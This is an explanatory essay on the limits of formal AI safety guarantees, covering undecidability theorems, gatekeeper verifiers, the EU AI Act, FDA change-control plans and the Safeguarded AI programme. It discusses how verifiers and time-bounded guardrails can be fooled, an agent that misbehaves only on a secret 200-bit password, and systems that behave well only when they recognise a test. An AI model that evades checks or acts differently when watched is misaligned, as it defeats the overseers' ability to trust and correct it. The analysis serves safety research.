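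The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is a well-known example. Its developers designed its roughly 8,700 lines of C code for verification, and in 2009 they completed a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The halting problem didn't prevent this, because the developers needed a proof about only one program and could change any part that was too hard to verify.

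A program that a verifier can't certify may still be provably safe. Pérez-Acle considers a rulebook that certifies programs as safe and is never wrong, and constructs a program that searches for its own certificate and opens a locked safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. So the certificate doesn't exist, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. This argument proves that the program is safe, provided the rulebook is never wrong. A second rulebook could include this proof, but it would fail to certify some other safe program.

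Such programs take deliberate effort to write. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from adversarially constructed programs and is not typical.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. This argument is a judgement about engineering that their theorem doesn't support. CSER replies that a very capable system doesn't have to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

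A machine that runs arbitrary programs can still have a guarantee. Suppose a robot runs any program a stranger gives it, but a shield checks each move before it reaches the motors. The shield can block a dangerous move when the program requests it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will. But it needs a sound model of which moves are dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate above zero. This holds for a procedure that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. A sound but incomplete verifier avoids such errors by sometimes giving no answer.

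### Agents that nobody built with a proof

The reply to the seL4 example is that learned agents aren't developed alongside a proof. Training selects a network's weights because they score well. If the agent then writes its own tools, or an attacker alters it, engineers have to judge a program they didn't design. Nayebi's theorem is about this situation. The verifier receives an agent after a hack, and the attacker may have turned it into any program.

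Franco and Gershenson bring the problem closer to language-model agents by constructing a single agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. For some tools, no algorithm can tell for every input whether this agent will do harm. They also show that a list of approved tools may not prevent this. If the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs any code it receives, the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data.

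This reply is right that such agents arrive without a proof and that no method is certain to find one. But a learned network of fixed size computes each output in a limited number of steps, which an arbitrary program may not do, and verifiers can already handle small trained networks such as ACAS Xu. A gatekeeper can also refuse any agent or tool that it can't certify. It could reject Franco and Gershenson's agent at once, because the agent contains an instruction to run a dangerous program. Pérez-Acle makes the general point that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It is harder to say how many useful tools would be on the list when an agent invents new ones every day.

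*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and proposes building models from operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned. The combination also needs a proof, because Franco and Gershenson show that individually safe agents can behave unsafely as a group.

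The same problem arises when agents modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether an agent's certified safety will survive its next change to itself. The paper accepts that a fixed system could be verified at one moment, but concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. That conclusion is too strong. A single proof covers every policy in a certified box of network weights, even though the policies behave differently, so an agent can move between them indefinitely and remain certified. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts restrictions of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, but they still allow lasting certification of an agent whose behaviour changes.

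### Checking only the first H steps

If nobody can check every agent for all time, a verifier could instead check just the first H steps. Nayebi calls this a "decidable island" and states that a verifier can quickly decide, for any agent, whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The method simulates the agent many times and records 1 for each run with a violation and 0 otherwise. It adds random noise to protect private data, and answers "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

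Suppose an agent tosses 200 coins and breaks a rule only if they all land heads. The probability of a violation is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The correct answer is "unsafe" because this is above zero, but the test will almost certainly return "safe". Running more simulations hardly helps. A computer that had run a billion every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1 in 10³³ chance of seeing a violation.

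A cleverer test is unlikely to fix this. Suppose the agent uses its coin tosses to choose values for the 200 variables of a 3-SAT formula, and breaks a rule exactly when those values make every clause true. The probability of a violation is then above zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast, reliable test for whether a probability is exactly zero would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most complexity theorists believe no fast method for 3-SAT exists.

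The proof needs a gap condition that Nayebi doesn't state:

**The agent's probability of a violation within H steps is either 0 or at least g, for some known g above 0.**

With a threshold of 1/4, g has to be about 1/2, and the average has to be accurate to within 1/4. Nayebi's proof guarantees accuracy only to within 1/2, but more runs would fix that.

For a smaller g, the verifier needs a lower threshold and more runs. Without the noise, the calculation is the same as for the robot's clean trials. Five clean runs rule out g = 1/2 with 95% confidence, but ruling out g = 2⁻²⁰⁰ takes about 5 × 10⁶⁰ clean runs. With the gap condition, Nayebi's result is close to an ordinary clean-test bound. It is useful because it applies to any agent the verifier can simulate, but it can't certify a probability of zero without the gap.

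A risk of 2⁻²⁰⁰ from coin tosses is too small to matter in practice. But if an agent misbehaves when it receives one particular 200-bit password, an attacker who knows the password can trigger the misbehavior every time, even though a random test message has only a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance of doing so.

A verifier can get an exact answer in finite time by going through all 2²⁰⁰ combinations of coin tosses. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit doesn't make exact checking fast, even for programs that involve no chance. For any checker that is always right, there is a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answered well before the time limit, the program would have time to make that answer false, so the checker has to use nearly all the time allowed. A program with only 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps before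 it has to repeat an earlier state, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Franco and Gershenson likewise find that the safety of agents with bounded memory and running time is decidable but intractable in the worst case. They add that a time limit changes which programs count as dangerous. If a guardrail classifies programs by their first million steps, a copy of a dangerous program that wastes a million steps before it starts will look harmless.

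### Four headlines with their conditions

The Max Planck Society presented the result of Alfonseca and colleagues to the public in a press text titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The table restates this headline and three others with the omitted words "every", "some" and "if" restored.

| Source | Headline | With its quantifiers and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | "We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines" | No single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. |
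| Franco and Gershenson | "Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified" | For every procedure that always answers "safe" or "unsafe", there is some agent about which it is wrong. |
| Nayebi | "provable guarantees in multi-step, partially observed environments" | If the discount factor is below 1/11, the weights are far enough apart and every sub-agent inherits the same utilities, the probability of failure within T rounds stays below a bound that grows at least elevenfold with each round. |
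| Plaut and colleagues | High reward in an "unknown, unbounded, and high-stakes environment without resets" | If the rules stay fixed, advice carries over between similar states and the mentor's policy comes from a known, learnable class, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its share of questions both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. |

Most of these papers and articles state their own limits. The Max Planck text explains further down that "no single algorithm" can solve the problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which also describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, observes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. Franco and Gershenson grant that someone could in principle prove a single agent safe. The abstract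 by Plaut and colleagues refers to "standard online learning assumptions", and the paper sets them out. Pérez-Acle lists claims the paper does not make, including that deployed agents fail and that gatekeeping is hopeless. Nayebi is less careful in the abstract, which doesn't mention any limit on the discount factor.

### Where the conditions get lost

Positive results tend to lose their conditions in four ways:

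- **An average becomes a promise about every moment.** For a state described by one number, the bound of Plaut and colleagues allows an average loss of about 3% over a million steps, if we ignore constants. An agent could meet it by losing everything for 30,000 steps in a row.
- **"Eventually" becomes "now".** The same theorem shows that the agent needs less and less help as runs get longer. But if a state takes ten numbers to describe, the agent still asks for help on about half of its steps in a run of a million.
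- **The original task becomes all tasks.** If somebody shortens SafeAdapt's guarantee to "the robot stays safe while it learns", the claim also covers the new floor, which the certificate does not.
- **Modelled harm becomes all harm.** Pérez-Acle defines a program as confidential if it publishes the same output whatever the secret is, and states that this definition ignores timing. A program that answers after a second if the secret is 0 and after an hour if it is 1 therefore counts as confidential, although anyone with a clock can work out the secret.

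## Reasons for limiting what a guarantee covers

A guarantee with all its conditions restored usually covers much less than its headline suggests, but it may still be the best kind available. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. No guarantee is possible without assumptions.
2. A narrow result shows which condition a wider result has to keep or replace.
3. Engineers can make some assumptions true.
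4. When an assumption stops being true, people can notice and act before harm occurs.

There is a serious objection to each of them.

### Assumptions are unavoidable, but people choose them

The "Heaven or Hell" problem showed that an agent with no prior information can't be sure of a good result, so a guarantee needs assumptions. Testing needs them too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that testing can't easily rule out the possibility that a system might behave well only because it recognises the test.

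They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The engineers' calculations are also limited in scope. They hold only up to a certain load, which is why some bridges have posted weight limits.

But the need for some assumptions doesn't justify any particular one. Researchers often choose an assumption because it makes a proof possible, which isn't evidence that it's true. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard calculation for redundant parts, such as a camera and a laser scanner that both look for obstacles. It assumes the parts fail independently and multiplies their failure rates, so if each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000, both fail together on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures happen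 in fog that blinds both, they fail together on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Engineers can partly answer this objection by calculating how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails. The 1% limit on the slippery floor holds for any slide probability up to about 5.6%. The sensor calculation has almost no such margin, because the risk of a joint failure doubles if one in 1,000 of each sensor's failures also disables the other.

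### Replacing one condition with another

A narrow theorem can help even people whose systems will never meet its conditions, because its proof shows what each condition is for. The regret bound of Cheung and colleagues requires an environment in which the agent can return from every state. Plaut and colleagues dropped that condition but had to give the agent a mentor.

However, the replacement condition can be harder to check than the original. An engineer can inspect a warehouse for places a robot couldn't get out of, but no inspection can establish that a human mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite VC dimension, or that Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has the true theory among its hypotheses. Someone deciding whether to switch on a machine may therefore find a narrow theorem more useful than a broad one if they can check only the narrow one's condition.

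Even a widely accepted assumption can be false. Proofs about operating systems generally assume that the processor keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. In January 2018, security researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that broke this protection on most Intel processors of the previous two decades. No proof about software could have revealed the flaw, but developers who had written the assumption down could tell which of their guarantees the attack affected.

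### Making the assumptions true

Designers can keep a hazard out of a system's environment instead of modelling it. Carmakers do this by designing a driving system to work only in certain conditions, which the engineering society SAE International calls its "operational design domain". These can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A driverless taxi might operate only in certain districts of one city and stop taking passengers in heavy snow. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It restricts them to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

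The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further and restricts learning itself. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, and excludes online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting in operation. Freezing the model makes the assumption of a fixed policy true, but the model can still go out of date, as happened with Behdin and colleagues' pendulum when its joint rusted.

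Companies also have commercial reasons to go beyond such limits. In 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, steering itself with Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. Tesla had intended the steering function for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2019, another driver died in Florida in a very similar crash, and the board listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor. A car that can't steer itself on most roads is harder to sell, though it is unclear how much competition had to do with Tesla's failure to restrict the system.

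### Noticing a departure in time

Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. The car asks the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, slows to a stop. Ammann plans a similar monitor for Safeguarded AI, to report observations that don't fit the model of the environment.

This may not happen soon enough, since the robot's detector took two weeks to detect a slightly more slippery floor. The fallback can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, its usual response to a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The taxi was still within its operational design domain, but its software had misclassified the collision, and pulling over is safe only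 if nobody is under the car.

Monitoring also fails if the people in charge don't know a guarantee's conditions, so it matters when readers drop them. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software from Ariane 4. Engineers had correctly concluded that certain values would always stay small enough on Ariane 4, so they left out code to handle larger ones. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. On its first flight, in June 1996, one of these values became too large, both navigation units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The inquiry board found no explanation of the engineers' conclusion in the source code and observed that the volume of other documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers.

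### Approving updates in advance

If regulators froze every medical model, manufacturers couldn't improve it as hospitals collected more data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers apply for approval of a device and its future updates together. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

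- **A description of modifications** lists the planned changes.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan. Under the usual rules, any other update needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan can't change the device's intended use.

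Such a plan resembles a certified region of network weights because both specify in advance which updates are acceptable. But a proof covers every policy in a certified region, whereas the FDA's approach relies on testing each new version.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. According to *Recital 128*, a change requires a new assessment if it may affect compliance, as a new operating system might, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

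The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change through learning. The Commission planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

A separate rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later receives. It requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to mitigate any loops that remain.

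Most of this does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The current dates are:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 43 (conformity assessment) | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15 for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
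| Article 15 for regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43 therefore already applies, but the requirements that an assessment would check have not yet taken effect. A system already on the market when they do generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Neither this exemption nor the recital that explains it mentions continual learning, so it is unclear whether learning alone could end the exemption.

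Other laws affect which of these rules apply to a particular product. For aircraft, the same regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. For medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly, as Team-NB, an association of bodies that certify these devices, points out. In December 2025, however, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of Annex I. Very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the wider proposal aims to speed up access to safe devices and make the industry more competitive.

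### An eye-screening model

Suppose a model examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, then refers some patients to a specialist and clears the rest. The regulator has approved a plan under which the manufacturer retrains the model every three months on new photographs from the same type of camera. The manufacturer may release a new version if a test on 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes, all kept out of training, shows with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of cases.

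**An update inside the range.** A retrained version detects 930 of the 1,000 cases. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for such patients is at least about 91.5%, so it releases the update without a new application. The plan also has to limit the number of attempts, because a version that detects exactly 90% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tried 20 such versions with independent results, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

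**An update outside the range.** The next version also warns of glaucoma, a different eye disease, which changes the program's intended purpose. The manufacturer therefore needs a new FDA application and, once the AI Act's requirements apply, a new conformity assessment in the EU, even if the new version is also better at finding diabetic damage.

**A change in the patients.** The manufacturer keeps the approved version, which detects 98% of advanced cases and 73% of early ones. In the test set, 80% of the cases are advanced, which gives the overall rate of 93%. Then a public health campaign brings in people at an earlier stage of the disease, and only 20% of cases are now advanced. The detection rate falls to

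0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 73% = 78%.

Out of every 1,000 patients with the disease, the program now misses 220 instead of 70. Nobody has updated the program, so no rule about updates applies. Repeating the approved test wouldn't reveal the extra misses, because its photographs still come from the old mix of patients and the score would stay at 93%.

Retraining could make the problem worse. Specialists see only the patients whom the program refers, so the manufacturer's data may record the 220 missed patients as healthy. The next version would then learn from these records to classify early disease as healthy. Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop.

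The change is also hard to see from the number of referrals. If one in ten patients has the disease and the program wrongly refers 10% of those without it, the share of patients it refers falls only from 18.3% to 16.8%. A better check is for specialists to examine 1,000 patients a month, chosen at random from those the program has cleared. They would find about 9 missed cases with the old mix of patients and about 26 with the new one. The manufacturer could also use their diagnoses to correct its training data.

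This check is part of monitoring after release, for which the AI Act has separate rules. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Article 15 may also be relevant. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in its provisions but conclude that robustness requires resilience to disruptions in performance. A change in the patients is arguably such a disruption.

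### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, has also narrowed its scope. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI and use it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025, the programme shifted its focus from specialised AI systems to tools. It cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper and moved the money to the tools. Its director at the time, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme later dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

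The programme, where Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, had hoped to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a chatbot. It dropped that round because it now regards one of its original hypotheses as false, namely that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This bears on the objection about competitive pressure, because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to pass through it.

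For its cybersecurity work, Ammann's programme is looking for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions about attackers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. The funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5–3.5 million per team and gave 31 October 2026 as the latest deadline. The programme has not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity round.

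HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, is a precedent for this work. In that programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

Safeguarded AI, Ammann's programme, has only preliminary results so far and has not reported a deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee. It lists 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, including one led by Kosoy on learning theory. The team working on a pharmaceutical supply chain project has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners.

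Limited guarantees suit cybersecurity because the proof covers the software an AI agent writes rather than the agent itself. The checker examines each program the agent submits, even if the agent has learned, changed its methods or tried to cheat. This avoids the problem of policies that change after certification, but only if the agent affects the world solely through the programs it submits. An agent that can also send email, for example, needs a separate guarantee for that.

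### What a guarantee should disclose

Safety engineers already make conditional claims in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, has separate symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether claims in the safety case still hold.

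A formal guarantee should come with the same information. For the eye-screening program, its main assumptions could look like this:

| Assumption | How someone checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the test set | Specialists examine 1,000 randomly chosen cleared patients each month | If they find more than 15 missed cases, specialists review every photograph until the program passes a new test |
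| Photographs come from the approved camera | The software reads the camera's identification code | The software rejects the photograph |
| Each update follows the approved plan | An auditor compares the version in use with the test records | The clinic goes back to the last approved version |
| The training data record the correct diagnosis | The manufacturer compares its records with the specialists' monthly findings | The manufacturer stops retraining and corrects the data |

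The limit of 15 missed cases is a compromise. With the old mix of patients, it would cause a false alarm in about 1.5% of months. With the new mix, it would fail to raise the alarm in about 1.2% of months. A lower limit would miss fewer changes but interrupt the clinic more often. The disclosure should also state that these figures assume the specialists make no mistakes.

It should also list the harms the guarantee leaves out. The approved test does not cover glaucoma, patients who wait too long for treatment after a referral, or stolen photographs.

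Three further details would help a clinic or regulator use the guarantee. The first is the exact version of the system it covers, because, as Ammann notes, people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. The second is how far each assumption can be wrong before the conclusion fails. For example, the detection rate stays above 90% as long as at least 68% of cases are advanced. The third is the risk in terms people can compare, such as missed cases per year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set limits in this form, with a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size.

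Disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the document as paperwork because they already believed the aircraft was safe. Each row of the table therefore needs a named person with the authority to stop the program.

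The table also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. If a patient is harmed in a way that no row explains, the manufacturer should treat the harm as evidence against the whole argument, even if every check in the table still passes.
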